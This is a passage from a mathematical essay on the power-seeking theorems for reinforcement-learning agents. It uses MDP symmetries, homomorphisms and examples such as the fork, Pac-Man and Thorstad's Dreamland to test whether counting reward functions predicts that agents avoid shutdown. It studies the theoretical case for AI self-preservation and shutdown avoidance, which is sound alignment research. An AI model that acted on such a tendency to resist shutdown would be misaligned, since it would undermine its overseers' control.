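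Only $g$ has to preserve the dynamics. The other members of $G$ can be any permutations, because the proof uses them only to decide which reward functions belong to the orbit. At J in the fork, for example, swapping R1 and R2 exchanges left and right. If the five states have distinct rewards, the 120 permutations therefore split evenly between the two actions at J. This agrees with the theorems of Turner and colleagues, since the options after each action contain a copy of the options after the other.

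An automorphism may also fix $s$, $a$ and $b$. Each action then has the same value under $gr$ as under $r$, so the choice between them is also the same. If every automorphism in a group fixes all three, all reward functions in the same orbit lead to the same choice. At the start of the fork, for example, swapping R1 and R2 fixes the state and the actions left and right, so it cannot turn a reward function that favours one action into one that favours the other.

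Thorstad gives a numerical example of how much this removes from the count. In the eight-state environment of Turner and colleagues, the agent can go to the terminal state O, which represents shutdown, to a room with states A1 and A2, or to a room with states B1 and B2. Thorstad imagines an agent that values O at 3, A1 and A2 at 2 each, B1 and B2 at 1 each, and the other states at 0. This agent prefers O. If the values of O and B2 are exchanged, the agent goes to the second room, and if those of O and A1 are exchanged instead, it goes to the first.

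Neither exchange preserves the dynamics, since O is the only state that the agent can never leave. Apart from the identity, the only permutation that preserves the dynamics swaps B1 and B2. Those two states have equal values, so the agent's orbit under the automorphisms contains only its own reward function. Every permuted version of this agent that avoids shutdown comes from a permutation that does not preserve the dynamics.

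However, restricting the permutations does not answer Thorstad's objection. Thorstad doubts that an agent could easily have had the permuted values, and that doubt can apply even when the permutation is an automorphism. A designer who wants the agent to end in R1 might never have asked for R2, however similar the two states are in the dynamics.

### No symmetry exchanges an action with a richer one

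The strongest conclusions of the power-seeking theorems apply when one action's options include a copy of another action's options and at least one more. Let $F_a$ be the set of visit distributions available from $s$ after first taking action $a$, and define $F_b$ similarly for $b$. Both sets are finite because a finite MDP has finitely many deterministic policies. By Result 3, if $F_b$ contains a copy of $F_a$ and at least one other member, no automorphism that fixes $s$ can exchange $a$ and $b$.

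An automorphism moves visit distributions along with policies:

$$f^{g\pi,\,gs} = g\,f^{\pi,s}$$

If $g$ fixes $s$ and takes $a$ to $b$, it matches the members of $F_a$ one to one with the members of $F_b$, so the two sets have the same size. But $F_b$ has at least one more member than $F_a$, so no such $g$ exists. The same argument applies to long-run outcomes.

Turner and Tadepalli make a similar comparison of sizes in a simplified Pac-Man with three outcomes: death, a cherry and an apple. Permuting the utilities can turn every choice of death into a choice of one of the fruits, but no single permutation can turn every choice of a fruit into a choice of death, because there are two fruits and only one death. Their argument concerns permutations of utilities in general, while result 3 concerns permutations that preserve the dynamics.

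No transition automorphism relates the two actions in the cases where Turner and colleagues prove a strict majority for the richer one. If an automorphism exchanges two actions, neither can have a majority. The asymmetry that makes one action richer is a feature of the dynamics, so the power-seeking theorems need permutations that ignore part of the dynamics.

Two sets of options can be the same size without being related by a symmetry. If we remove R2 from the fork and let both actions at J lead to R1, left and right each leave one option, but the route to R1 is still longer. A larger set of options also does not always win the count. In the slippery fork, right still offered two options and left only one, yet left won some orbits.

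### Exchangeable outcomes share the probability

Symmetries of the dynamics can also limit how often an agent ends up with a particular long-run outcome. Let $d_1, \dots, d_n$ be long-run outcomes available from the start state, and suppose that for each $i$ there is an automorphism $g_i$ that fixes the start state and turns $d_1$ into $d_i$. Suppose also that the reward function is drawn from a prior distribution over reward functions that is invariant under these automorphisms and gives ties probability zero. Result 4 is that each outcome then has the best average reward with probability at most $1/n$.

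By result 1, $d_1$ is optimal for $r$ exactly when $d_i$ is optimal for $g_i r$. Since the prior treats $r$ and $g_i r$ alike, all $n$ outcomes have the same probability $p$ of being optimal. Without ties, at most one of them can be optimal at a time, so

$$np \le 1 \quad\Rightarrow\quad p \le \frac{1}{n}$$

If no other outcome can be optimal, $p$ is exactly $1/n$. The condition on ties is necessary because if all states always have equal reward, the prior is invariant under every permutation of the states, but each outcome is optimal with probability 1.

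This gives a version of shutdown avoidance that respects the dynamics. Suppose an agent faces ten buttons, each of which leads directly to a different terminal state, one of them shutdown. Every permutation of the terminal states, with the buttons renamed to match, is an automorphism. Under an invariant prior without ties, shutdown is therefore optimal with probability 1/10 and avoiding it with probability 9/10. Avoidance can have a majority here because shutdown is compared with nine other outcomes, each an exact counterpart of it.

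However, this result fails if even a short corridor separates the shutdown button from the shutdown state, because no automorphism can then exchange shutdown with any other terminal state. The other nine are still exchangeable, so each is optimal with probability at most 1/9, but shutdown can now be optimal with any probability from 0 to 1. The corridor makes no difference to an agent that maximises average reward, so requiring a permutation to preserve every step of the dynamics is stricter than necessary for such an agent.

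### Four groups and one fork

The original fork can be used to compare different requirements. Score policies by average reward and give the five states distinct rewards. Of the 120 possible arrangements, 40 favour left and 80 favour right. A group of permutations divides these arrangements into orbits, and the division depends on the group:

| Permutations allowed | Size of group | Number of orbits | Share of each orbit that favours right |
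|---|---|---|---|
| transition automorphisms | 2 | 60 | none or all |
| the identity and the swap of L and R1 | 2 | 60 | half or all |
| symmetries of the outcome set {L, R1, R2} | 12 | 10 | two-thirds |
| all state permutations | 120 | 1 | two-thirds |

The automorphisms are the identity and the swap of R1 and R2. Their 60 orbits are all unanimous, with 20 favouring left and 40 favouring right. This gives another two-to-one majority only if we weight the orbits equally, which the dynamics do not require. For example, a prior that always gives L the highest reward is invariant under the automorphisms and favours left with certainty.

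The group generated by swapping L and R1 is the same size but gives a different result. In 40 of its orbits, L has the highest reward of the three terminal states in one arrangement and R1 has it in the other, so one arrangement favours left and the other favours right. In the remaining 20, R2 has the highest reward in both arrangements, so both favour right. Right is therefore favoured in at least half of every orbit.

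A symmetry of the outcome set is a state permutation that maps the set of attainable long-run outcomes onto itself. In the fork, it can permute L, R1 and R2 in six ways and either swap start and J or leave them alone, which gives 12 permutations. Each of the three terminal states has the highest reward of the three in 4 of the 12 arrangements in an orbit, so going right is optimal in 8. Allowing the other 108 permutations joins the ten orbits into one, but the share in which going right is optimal stays at two thirds.

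Symmetries of the outcome set obey their own version of result 1. For a long-run outcome $d$ and such a symmetry $\phi$, moving the outcome and the rewards together leaves the average reward unchanged:

$$(\phi d)\cdot(\phi r) = d \cdot r$$

Since $\phi$ only rearranges the attainable outcomes, it turns the best outcome for $r$ into the best outcome for $\phi r$. The proof of result 4 then works without further changes. L, R1 and R2 are exchangeable in this wider sense, so each is optimal with probability 1/3 under any prior that is invariant under these permutations and has no ties. Under the automorphisms alone, only R1 and R2 are exchangeable, so each is optimal with probability at most 1/2, and L can be optimal with any probability.

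In the fork, a permutation that preserves the one-step dynamics (an automorphism) cannot swap L and R1, because the agent reaches L sooner. A permutation that has to preserve only the set of attainable long-run outcomes can swap them, since the agent can stay in either state forever. Both kinds of symmetry lead to correct theorems, but automorphisms support predictions about the agent's route as well as where it ends up, at every discount rate. Symmetries of the outcome set support predictions only about where the agent ends up, and only if it maximises average reward.

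Every automorphism that fixes the start state is also a symmetry of the outcome set, but some symmetries of the outcome set, such as the swap of L and R1, are not automorphisms. Adding this one swap to the automorphisms is enough to produce the two-thirds result, because repeatedly swapping L with R1 and R1 with R2 can put the three terminal states in any of their six orders.

Turner and colleagues require even less than a symmetry of the outcome set. In their eight-state environment, exchanging A1 with B1 and A2 with B2 turns the outcome of staying in B2 into an unattainable one. Their proof still works because it doesn't require the exchange to turn every outcome in the richer set into an attainable one.

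### Smaller groups give stronger theorems

Ravindran lets any subgroup of an MDP's automorphism group define a reduced MDP, and a smaller subgroup merges fewer states. Similarly, adding permutations to a group joins its orbits of reward functions into larger ones. Each larger orbit is a union of smaller ones, so if right wins at least half of every small orbit, it also wins at least half of every large one. The converse does not hold, because in the fork right wins two-thirds of the single orbit under all 120 permutations but never wins in some orbits under the automorphisms.

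A claim about every orbit is therefore stronger when it uses fewer permutations. It also applies to more priors, since invariance under a small group is easier to satisfy than invariance under a large one. Turner and colleagues state their theorems for all state permutations, but their proof pairs each reward function $r$ with only one other, $\phi r$, so it establishes the majority for the group containing only $\phi$ and the identity. To apply the theorem to a prior, one has to defend only the prior's invariance under $\phi$, not under every rearrangement of the rewards.

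Later theorems restrict the count in another way, to a set of admissible reward functions. Turner and Tadepalli allow for permutations that may map a reward function out of this set. They count only the members of an orbit that lie inside the set, and their theorem applies only if the exchanges it uses also keep reward functions inside it. Krakovna and Kramar adopt the same definition in *Power-seeking can be probable and predictive for trained agents* (2023).

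This condition restricts the reward functions, whereas the automorphism condition restricts the permutations, but with either one the theorem may imply nothing about the fork. For example, if every admissible reward function gives L the highest reward, exchanging L with R1 always produces an inadmissible one. The theorem then does not apply, and left is optimal for every admissible reward function.

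### Adding a discount rate

Exchanging L and R1 at least preserves the set of outcomes under average reward, but not under discounting. When the fork has an extra state W on the way to L and $\gamma = 0.9$, Turner and colleagues' Proposition 6.9 uses the exchange of W with J and L with R1 to show that right tends to be optimal.

This exchange of J and W does not preserve the dynamics, because J leads to either of two terminal states while W leads only to L. It does not preserve the set of attainable visit distributions either, because it turns the path through J to R2 into a path through W to R2, which does not exist.

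At this discount rate, the permutations that preserve the set of visit distributions from start are exactly the automorphisms. Every journey makes 1 discounted visit to start, 0.9 to an intermediate state and 8.1 to a terminal state. Because these numbers differ, a permutation that preserves the set cannot exchange states between the three roles. It also cannot exchange J with W, or L with R1 or R2, because J lies on two of the journeys and W on only one, so the only such permutation besides the identity is the swap of R1 and R2.

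Suppose one state has a reward of 1 and the others 0. Left is strictly better if the reward is on W or L, and right is strictly better if it is on J, R1 or R2. If it is on start, the two tie. The groups arrange these six placements as follows:

| Permutations allowed | Orbits that favour left | Orbits that favour right | Other orbits |
|---|---|---|---|
| transition automorphisms | {W}, {L} | {J}, {R1, R2} | {start}, a tie |
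| the identity and the exchange in the theorem | none | {R2} | {W, J} and {L, R1}, split evenly; {start}, a tie |
| all 720 state permutations | none | all six placements, by 3 to 2 with one tie | none |

A prior over rewards can be unchanged by every symmetry of this environment and still make left always optimal. Let the reward of L be uniform between 2 and 3, and let the rewards of the other five states be independent and uniform between 0 and 1. Swapping R1 and R2 leaves this prior unchanged, and ties have probability zero. Excluding the first step's reward, which both routes share, left is worth at least $8.1 \times 2 = 16.2$ and right is worth at most $0.9 + 8.1 = 9$, so left is always optimal.

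If all six rewards are instead independent and uniform between 0 and 1, right is optimal with probability about 0.666. This prior is invariant under all 720 permutations of the rewards. Both priors are invariant under the automorphisms, so a theorem that uses only automorphisms must hold for both and therefore cannot show that right is favoured.

The first prior is consistent with Turner and colleagues' theorem. The theorem considers it together with five permuted versions, in which the range from 2 to 3 can belong to another state. The agent is more likely to go right under four of these six priors and left under the other two. Someone confident that the designers chose L as the target can accept the theorem and still expect the agent to go left.

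### When the reward function itself is symmetric

The results so far compare different reward functions, but often the reward function is known and a symmetry $g$ leaves it unchanged, so that $gr = r$. Its orbit under $g$ then has only one member. If $g$ also fixes a state and exchanges two actions there, result 2 requires the orbit to split evenly between those actions. With one member, this is possible only if the two actions are equally good.

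Result 1 becomes

$$\Pi^{\star}(r) = g\,\Pi^{\star}(r)$$

The set of optimal policies is symmetric, but an individual optimal policy may not be. For example, when R1 and R2 have equal rewards, the symmetry turns an optimal policy that goes left at J into one that goes right.

At least one optimal policy is always equivariant. *Equivariant Reinforcement Learning for Clifford Quantum Circuit Synthesis* (2026) gives a short proof for deterministic environments with discounting. The paper's agent learns to build a class of quantum circuits one gate at a time. Renaming the qubits, the basic units of a quantum computer, doesn't change a circuit's cost or a gate's effect, as long as the gates are renamed to match.

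The proof relies on the symmetry of optimal action values, which also follows from the homomorphism theorem. By this symmetry, relabelling the optimal actions in $s$ gives the optimal actions in $gs$. A policy that chooses uniformly among the optimal actions in each state is therefore equivariant, and it is optimal because it takes only optimal actions.

The paper extends the proof to tasks with a limited number of steps by adding the number of remaining steps to the state. According to Ravindran, Zinkevich and Balch had already shown in 2001 that the values are symmetric, and they suggested copying the value learned for a state and action to all their symmetric counterparts.

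*Equivariant Action Sampling for Reinforcement Learning and Planning* (2024) states more broadly that "the optimal policy" of a symmetric MDP is equivariant. This is true if there is only one optimal policy, but when actions tie, as at J, some optimal policies are equivariant and others are not.

### Why a deterministic agent has to break ties

Choosing uniformly requires randomness, and many agents are deterministic. For example, suppose an agent moves among five places in a row, called G1, A, M, B and G2. From M it can step to A or B. From A it can step to G1 or back to M, and from B it can step to G2 or back to M. G1 and G2 are terminal and give a reward of 1 per step, and the other places give no reward. Reflecting the row about M is an MDP automorphism.

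The reflection fixes M and exchanges the two actions there. A deterministic agent must choose one of them, and the mirror image of its policy chooses the other. Its policy therefore cannot be equivariant, even though it can be optimal. If M also had a door leading straight to a third terminal state with the same reward, the reflection could leave that door in place. The agent could then take the door, and its policy could be equivariant.

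An MDP has a deterministic policy that is both optimal and equivariant exactly when every state $s$ has an optimal action that is fixed by every symmetry that fixes $s$. The condition is necessary because an equivariant policy chooses the relabelled action in the relabelled state, so any symmetry that fixes $s$ must also fix the action chosen there. It is sufficient because we can choose such an action at one state $s$ in each orbit and use the symmetries to copy the choice to the rest of the orbit. If two symmetries $g$ and $h$ take $s$ to the same state, then applying $g$ and undoing $h$ fixes $s$ and therefore the chosen action, so $g$ and $h$ copy the same action to that state.

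The quantum-circuit agent faces this problem when swapping any of the qubits leaves its target unchanged. An equivariant policy must then give gates of the same kind equal probability on every qubit. If the trained agent is run by taking the most probable gate at each step and several gates tie, another rule has to pick one, such as taking the first in the list. After that gate, the qubits are no longer interchangeable, and the policy can give different probabilities to the same kind of gate on different qubits.

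A tie-breaking rule can also make behaviour lopsided in a perfectly symmetric environment. If a thousand agents stand at M and all break ties by taking the first action on the same list, they all go the same way. The symmetry implies that both directions are equally good, but it implies that half of the agents will choose each direction only if their tie-breaking rule is also symmetric.

### Averaging a policy over its mirror images

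Another way to obtain an equivariant policy is to average an existing one over the group. For a finite group $G$ with $|G|$ members, the averaged policy is

$$\bar\pi(a \mid s) = \frac{1}{|G|} \sum_{g \in G} \pi(ga \mid gs)$$

If $\pi$ is optimal from every state, so is $\bar\pi$. Because the sets of optimal actions match, each term in the sum gives positive probability only to actions that are optimal in $s$. A mixture of optimal actions is still optimal. This is a second proof that an equivariant optimal policy exists.

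*Equivariant Action Sampling for Reinforcement Learning and Planning* goes further and argues that, for an unbiased policy, the averaged version is always better. Its reason is that, by the triangle inequality, the averaged policy's action is no further from the optimal one than the original policy's action is on average across all the mirrored versions of a situation. But a smaller distance does not always bring a higher return, as the row of five places shows.

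Suppose that a policy goes from M to A and then from A to G1. At B it makes the mistake of stepping back to M, but an agent that starts at M never gets to B. From M the policy reaches a goal in two steps, which is the best possible result and is worth 8.1 at $\gamma = 0.9$. The averaged policy goes from M to A or B with equal probability. At A and B it steps out with probability one half and back with probability one half, because the average mixes the correct action at A with the mistake at B. It needs four steps on average to reach a goal, and its value $v$ from M satisfies

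$$v = 0.81\left(\tfrac12 \times 10 + \tfrac12 v\right) \quad\Rightarrow\quad v \approx 6.8$$

The original policy did well from M because it broke the symmetry and stayed on the side where it acted well. Averaging can harm a policy that is optimal only along the path it usually takes, but not one that is optimal everywhere.

### Symmetric behaviour without a symmetric reward

The set of optimal policies is symmetric if $gr = r$, but this condition is not necessary. By result 1, it is enough that $r$ and $gr$ have the same optimal policies. Joosten's hidden symmetries use this fact.

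Suppose that, in the row of five places, we add a bonus of 0.9 for stepping from M to A and a penalty of 1 for any step out of A. The reward function is no longer symmetric, because the mirrored steps through B have neither. An agent that passes through A gains 0.9 immediately and loses 1 a step later. Discounting reduces that loss to 0.9, so the two cancel. This is an instance of the reward shaping described earlier, with $\Phi(\mathrm{A}) = 1$ and $\Phi = 0$ elsewhere. Someone who checked only the rewards would find no symmetry, although A and B are still equally good choices from M.

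## Do the predictions depend on how finely states are described?

Predictions depend on how finely states are described if they come from counting reward functions over every state in a model. Splitting one state into copies that behave alike adds reward functions to the count, and enough copies can reverse the result. The right number of copies depends on which differences between situations can affect the agent's reward, and the dynamics do not determine this. The count therefore needs an assumption about the agent's goals before it supports any prediction.

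### Splitting a state

Replace L in the fork with $k$ terminal states and give start a separate action leading to each. Going left now means taking any of these actions. Score policies by average reward, and draw the reward of every state independently from the same continuous distribution. The agent can choose among $k+2$ terminal states, and each is equally likely to have the highest reward, so

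$$\Pr(\text{left optimal}) = \frac{k}{k+2}$$

This share is one-third for the original fork and 83 per cent with ten copies of L. Counting orbits gives the same shares for any set of distinct rewards. Theorem 6.13 of Turner and colleagues also switches to favouring left when there are three or more copies of L, because the outcomes on the left then contain a copy of those on the right.

If the copies must all have the same reward, they act as a single state, and the probability returns to one-third for any $k$.

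Splitting can also make left less attractive. Suppose there is only one action to the left and chance picks the copy. Left is then worth the mean $A$ of the $k$ rewards. With rewards uniform between 0 and 1, R1 and R2 both fall below $A$ with probability $A^2$. Since $A$ has mean 1/2 and variance $1/(12k)$,

$$\Pr(\text{left optimal}) = \mathbb{E}[A^2] = \frac14 + \frac{1}{12k}$$

| Copies of L | Agent picks the copy | Chance picks the copy | Copies share a reward |
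|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 33% | 33% | 33% |
| 3 | 60% | 28% | 33% |
| 10 | 83% | 26% | 33% |
| 100 | 98% | 25% | 33% |

The effect can vanish even when the copies' rewards are only nearly equal. Suppose each copy's reward is a common amount, uniform between 0 and 1, plus its own bonus of at most 0.01. Left is then optimal with a probability of at most about 0.343, even if the agent can choose among a million copies. The orbit count still gives $k/(k+2)$, because it includes permutations that give one copy R1's reward and another J's. Using this count amounts to assuming that the rewards of two copies can differ as freely as those of any two states.

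### A blog that nobody reads

A critic raised the following problem in the forum discussions of the power-seeking theorems. Suppose a student writes about every action in a blog that nobody reads, and we include the text of the blog in the state. Different courses of action then never lead to the same state. The graph of the environment's states becomes a tree with the same number of branches at every point, and if rewards are independent and identically distributed, every state has the same POWER.

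We can add such a log to the fork and let it record the first two actions. If the agent goes left, the log still has one more action to record, so L becomes two final states, one for each possible entry. R1 and R2 remain one final state each. After the first action, L and J now both have a POWER of 2/3, and the probability that left is optimal rises from 1/3 to 1/2. Each further action the log records doubles the number of final states on both sides, so the probability stays at 1/2.

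The result is very different if L represents shutdown and an agent that is off can't write to the log. L then remains a single state, while a log of $n$ actions gives the right-hand side $2^{n-1}$ final states. With eleven actions, the right-hand side has 1,024 final states, and left is optimal with a probability of 1 in 1,025.

Turner drew this distinction when the critic compared the log to a security camera whose recordings are part of the state. A dead agent cannot affect what the camera records, so the usual argument for avoiding death applies. The critic replied that the environment may hold a full record without any log or camera. If a deterministic environment can run backwards, its present state reveals everything the agent has done, except where two actions have the same effect.

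They also discussed a sales chatbot whose state is all the text written so far, including messages it sends after the customer has closed the browser window. Nothing that happens to the customer limits what the chatbot can write next, so POWER is the same in every state. Turner accepted this and concluded that most goals defined over the text favour no particular kind of message. The critic found it absurd that adding a log with no influence on anything else could remove a tendency to seek power.

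Turner replied that the tendency disappears only for goals that can depend on the log. Such goals can reward any sequence of actions, however pointless. Reward functions that ignore the log still favour the same options as before. Both suggested giving simpler reward functions more weight, but that is an assumption about goals and can't be derived from the dynamics.

### Does the agent's input fix the states?

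Turner once accepted that the theorems depend on subjective modelling choices, but later rejected this. A trained policy receives an observation and outputs an action. Its designers decide how to encode both, for example as Pac-Man screens and numbered commands. If the next observation depends only on the current one and the action, these encodings and the dynamics together determine the rewardless MDP, so an analyst can't add copies of states at will.

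Turner's example is the claim that being caught by Pac-Man's red ghost is actually 5 googolplex different terminal states. (A googolplex is 1 followed by $10^{100}$ zeros.) This is a claim about how the agent encodes states, and Turner calls it "falsifiable and false". If it were true, reward functions could distinguish all these versions of death, and optimal policies would tend to make Pac-Man die immediately.

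This reply works against someone who invents copies for a particular agent. But another participant objected that it only moves the subjective choice to the design of the interface. Pac-Man could be described with just three states (the start, being caught and surviving forever), and survival would then not make up a majority of the outcomes. Turner answered that a future agent's encoding is an empirical matter, and that we can average our predictions over the encodings we think likely. Turner also thought it plausible, but did not claim, that the choice of encoding makes little difference in practice.

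In principle, the predictions can depend heavily on how finely states are described. Many arcade games let players enter three initials after losing. Suppose that Pac-Man did this only after a death and then displayed the initials for ever. Death would lead to $26^3 = 17{,}576$ final screens, each a different input to the policy. If survival led to 1,000 final screens, dying would be optimal with a probability of about 95 per cent under independent rewards. This result is correct for reward functions that may depend on the initials as much as on anything else on the screen, but it is a poor guide to agents whose designers would never reward one set of initials over another.

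The observation encoding determines which differences a policy can respond to, but the reward may depend on other differences. A cleaning robot's camera records the pattern of the wallpaper, although the robot's reward may depend only on dirt. Conversely, a supervisor may reward the robot for something the camera cannot record. The reward is then not a function of the observation, and an MDP built from the observations lacks some distinctions that affect the reward.

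### Dreamland

Thorstad (2024), in *What power-seeking theorems do not show*, points out that the argument for shutdown avoidance relies on representing shutdown as a single state. In the eight-state environment of Turner and colleagues, Thorstad replaces that state, O, with a network of states called Dreamland. The agent can move from any state in Dreamland to any other in one step but can never leave. Each state stands for a harmless internal process such as counting sheep.

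If Dreamland is large enough, it contains a copy of everything the agent can do in either of the two rooms, so the theorems imply that agents tend to enter it. Three states are enough if the agent can also stay where it is, with one corresponding to K and the others to B1 and B2. More states increase the majority. Suppose Dreamland has $m$ states, all rewards are distinct and the agent maximises average reward. It settles in Dreamland whenever the highest reward among those $m$ states and A1, A2, B1 and B2 lies in Dreamland, which happens in at least this share of the arrangements:

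$$\frac{m}{m+4}$$

With 36 states, this is 90 per cent.

Thorstad's 2026 paper argues that defenders of the theorems face a dilemma. They can accept that most agents would enter Dreamland, but then the danger is easy to remedy, since we could teach agents about Dreamland and let them count sheep. Or they can say that a sophisticated agent would recognise the trick and value all of Dreamland's states similarly. Thorstad has considerable sympathy for this reply, but argues that it abandons the kind of counting that led to the prediction of shutdown avoidance.

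A defender who takes the first option can deny that the remedy is easy. An agent that can count sheep in Dreamland can probably count them elsewhere too. Suppose there are $N$ final outcomes outside Dreamland, and the agent can combine each of them with any of the $m$ sheep counts. If all these combinations have independent, identically distributed rewards, Dreamland is optimal with probability

$$\frac{m}{m + Nm} = \frac{1}{N+1}$$

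This is the same as for a single shutdown state, so enlarging Dreamland does not help. It would help only if Dreamland had many states that the agent could not have elsewhere and the agent's reward depended on them. A designer with that much control over the reward could probably reward shutdown directly.

The second option has a more general defence. If all of Dreamland's states have the same reward, a homomorphism merges them into one terminal state, which restores the original eight-state environment. The count then favours avoiding shutdown, as before. So treating Dreamland as one state does not rule out counting the others separately.

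But the defender has to explain why rewards may differ between A1 and B1 but not between two sheep counts. If the agent also valued everything in the two rooms equally, there would be only two outcomes to compare and neither would have a majority. The explanation can't come from the dynamics, because it concerns what agents are likely to value. Thorstad's dilemma therefore leaves the theorems intact but refutes the idea that an environment's structure is enough to show that agents will avoid shutdown.

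### Dynamics alone do not separate states

Homomorphisms make the missing assumption precise. Suppose every state in an MDP has the same reward $c$. Send all states to a single state $\ast$, and all actions to a single action that leads back to it and earns $c$. This map is a homomorphism, because there is only one group and the agent always stays in it:

$$\sum_{s'} P(s' \mid s,a) = 1 = \bar P(\ast \mid \ast), \qquad r(s) = c = \bar r(\ast)$$

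Every MDP with a constant reward therefore reduces to one state, whatever its dynamics. Without rewards, a homomorphism only has to satisfy the equation for the probabilities, and the map to one state always does. So we never have to distinguish two states because of the dynamics alone.

The predictions depend on which features of a state can affect the reward. Let $\varphi(s)$ record all such features of state $s$. We first group states with the same $\varphi(s)$, then apply the splitting procedure for homomorphisms to these groups. This gives the smallest MDP that works for every reward function of these features.

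For the fork with ten copies of L, this gives a different answer for each choice of features. The last column assumes that each value of the features has an independent reward from the same continuous distribution:

| Rewards may depend on | States after merging | Left optimal |
|---|---|---|
| nothing | 1 | always, tied with right |
| whether the agent is in a copy of L | 3 | 50% |
| the agent's state, ignoring which copy of L it is in | 5 | 33% |
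| the exact state | 14 | 83% |

In the second row, J, R1 and R2 merge because an agent in any of them can never reach L. An agent in Start can reach L, so Start stays separate.

Predictions can still depend on how finely states are described when only transition automorphisms are allowed. For an agent that starts at J, swapping R1 and R2 is an automorphism, so under an invariant prior without ties each is optimal with probability 1/2. Now split R1 into two terminal copies, each with its own action. All three terminal states are exchangeable, so the same reasoning gives R2 a probability of 1/3. If the copies must share a reward, the prior is no longer invariant under swapping one of them with R2, and the 1/3 result does not follow. We should therefore merge states that no permitted reward can distinguish before looking for symmetries.

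### What equal predictions require

Two descriptions of the same situation should lead to the same prediction. To state this exactly, take a map from a detailed MDP onto a coarser one that preserves summed transition probabilities, with $f$ for states and $g_s$ for actions. Each reward function $\bar r$ on the coarser MDP has a matching one on the detailed MDP:

$$r(s) = \bar r(f(s))$$

Draw $\bar r$ from a prior and use the matching $r$ in the detailed MDP. The map is then a homomorphism for every draw, so action values agree and

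$$\Pr(a \text{ optimal in } s) = \Pr(g_s(a) \text{ optimal in } f(s))$$

Descriptions with matching priors therefore always give equal predictions. Predictions can differ when a rule, such as drawing every state's reward independently, produces a new prior for each description. Independent drawing gives priors that do not match for the fork and its version with ten copies of L, which is why their predictions are 33 and 83 per cent.

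No rule based only on the dynamics can be informative without depending on how finely states are described. Every rewardless MDP maps onto the one-state MDP, whose reward functions correspond only to constant reward functions on the original MDP. A rule whose priors had to match under every map that preserves the dynamics would therefore have to give all states the same reward, which would make every policy optimal.

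A broader prior does not help by itself. The forum post *categorical measure theoretic approach to optimal policies* objects that Turner and colleagues count within separate orbits, using permutations that ignore the structure of the MDP. It argues that "most" should refer to a broad prior over all distributions of rewards. The post considers two such priors and finds neither satisfactory, because both give the uniform distribution too central a place. The first draws a single reward function uniformly and uses the distribution that puts all its probability on that function. The second is a Dirichlet process, a standard way to generate random distributions, centred on the uniform distribution. Under both priors, the average probability that left is optimal in the split fork is still $k/(k+2)$.

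The same difficulty arises outside MDPs. Halpern and Koller, in *Representation Dependence in Probabilistic Inference*, describe someone who knows nothing about an object and asks whether it is colourful. If "colourful" is the only property in the language, symmetry suggests a probability of 1/2. If "colourful" instead means red, blue or green, and each of these may be true or false, there are eight combinations. Seven of them make the object colourful, so the same reasoning gives 7/8. The person's information implies only that the probability lies between 0 and 1.

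Halpern and Koller prove that if a method must reach the same conclusions under every legitimate change of representation, it can do little more than logical deduction from non-probabilistic information. As a compromise, they propose requiring the conclusions to stay the same only under a restricted class of changes. For example, we might allow replacing "colourful" with "red, blue or green", but not "red" with "sparrow". The choice of language then carries information about which distinctions matter.

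The corresponding compromise for MDPs is to fix the features $\varphi$ and one prior over reward functions of those features. Descriptions that preserve the features must then give equal predictions. Extra copies of L with the same features don't change the predictions, and a blog matters only if the reward may depend on what it contains.

The counting argument becomes less general when rewards are defined over chosen features. "Most reward functions" then means most reward functions of those features, so distinct states no longer add to a majority unless their features differ. Someone who argues that most agents would avoid shutdown has to show that the agents' rewards distinguish many ways of staying on and few ways of being off. This is plausible for many tasks, because people usually build machines for what they do while running. But it is an assumption about designers and training that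 can't be established by counting states.

### A comparison that needs no count

Some comparisons hold under every redescription. Suppose J in the fork had a third action, leading to L. Going right would then keep all three terminal states available, while going left would keep only L. Under average reward, right would therefore be at least as good as left for every reward function. This would still hold if L were split into copies, as long as J led to all of them. Splitting L would change only the probability that right is strictly better, which is $2/(k+2)$ with $k$ independent copies.

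The same reasoning applies to an agent that can reliably switch itself off at any later time. If it maximises average reward, staying on for one more step does not lower that average and keeps available every outcome that switching off now would provide. Staying on is therefore always among its best first moves, although it may eventually switch itself off.

In the original fork, neither action keeps open every outcome that the other does, so this kind of comparison doesn't rank them. *Will artificial agents pursue power by default?* argues similarly that, in many situations, an agent's options can't be ranked by any notion of power that a wide range of goals would favour, so instrumental convergence doesn't help predict its choice. According to the paper, predictions should be better for agents that have a chance to gain absolute or near-absolute power. An agent with absolute power could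 bring about anything its other options allowed, so the comparison would not depend on how finely the outcomes are described.

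## Which goals may be permuted?

To forecast behaviour from a count over an orbit, we need a prior over goals, and the forecast is reliable only if that prior is fairly even across the orbit. Designers don't choose goals evenly, because they reward things they can observe, such as points scored or dirt removed, and nobody would write most rearrangements of such a reward. Whether a tendency still holds depends on which rearrangements remain plausible.

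### From a count to a probability

For single reward functions, the "most" statement is equivalent to a statement about probabilities. The option set $B$ wins at least as much of every orbit as $A$ does exactly when

$$\Pr(v_B > v_A) \ge \Pr(v_A > v_B)$$

under every prior that stays the same when we relabel the states.

The inequality for probabilities implies the inequality for counts. For any reward function $r$, the prior that makes all members of its orbit equally likely is invariant, because relabelling only shuffles these members. The inequality for this prior is the count itself. The inequality for counts also implies the inequality for probabilities. Suppose we draw $r$ from any invariant prior and then shuffle its rewards among the states at random. The shuffle leaves the prior unchanged, but for a given $r$ it makes every member of the orbit equally likely. By the count, $B$ is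 then at least as likely to win as $A$ within each orbit, and therefore overall.

An uneven prior can still give the same verdict if the majority is large enough. In the cases that Turner and Tadepalli cover, each reward function that favours $A$ has $n$ partners that favour $B$, and no two functions share a partner. Suppose the prior makes a function that favours $A$ at most $K$ times as likely as any one of its partners. Then

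$$\Pr(v_B > v_A) \ge \frac{n}{K}\,\Pr(v_A > v_B)$$

In the fork under average reward, $n = 2$, so right is still at least as likely to be optimal as left even if designers are twice as likely to put the highest reward on L as on R1 alone or R2 alone. With a million partners, $B$ still has a probability of at least 99.9 per cent when $K = 1{,}000$, ignoring ties.

Giving simpler goals more weight can cancel this advantage. Suppose each extra bit in a goal's shortest description halves its probability. We can describe a partner by describing the original reward function and specifying which of the $n$ exchanges to apply. This adds about $\log_2 n$ bits to the original's description, plus a fixed number $c$ for the instructions. Each partner then has at least $2^{-c}/n$ times the original's probability, so all $n$ together have at least $2^{-c}$ times that probability, a bound that doesn't depend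 on $n$. The partners may have shorter descriptions, but their number alone no longer gives $B$ a majority.

### Rewards built from features

Turner later conceded that the power-seeking theorems treat the set of rewards people might specify as closed under permutation, and called this unrealistic. A football-playing agent gains points for a touchdown. Most permutations of that reward would give high and low values to game positions with no simple rule behind them. Turner therefore looked at rewards that are weighted sums of observed features,

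$$r(s) = \sum_i \alpha_i\, \mathrm{feat}_i(s)$$

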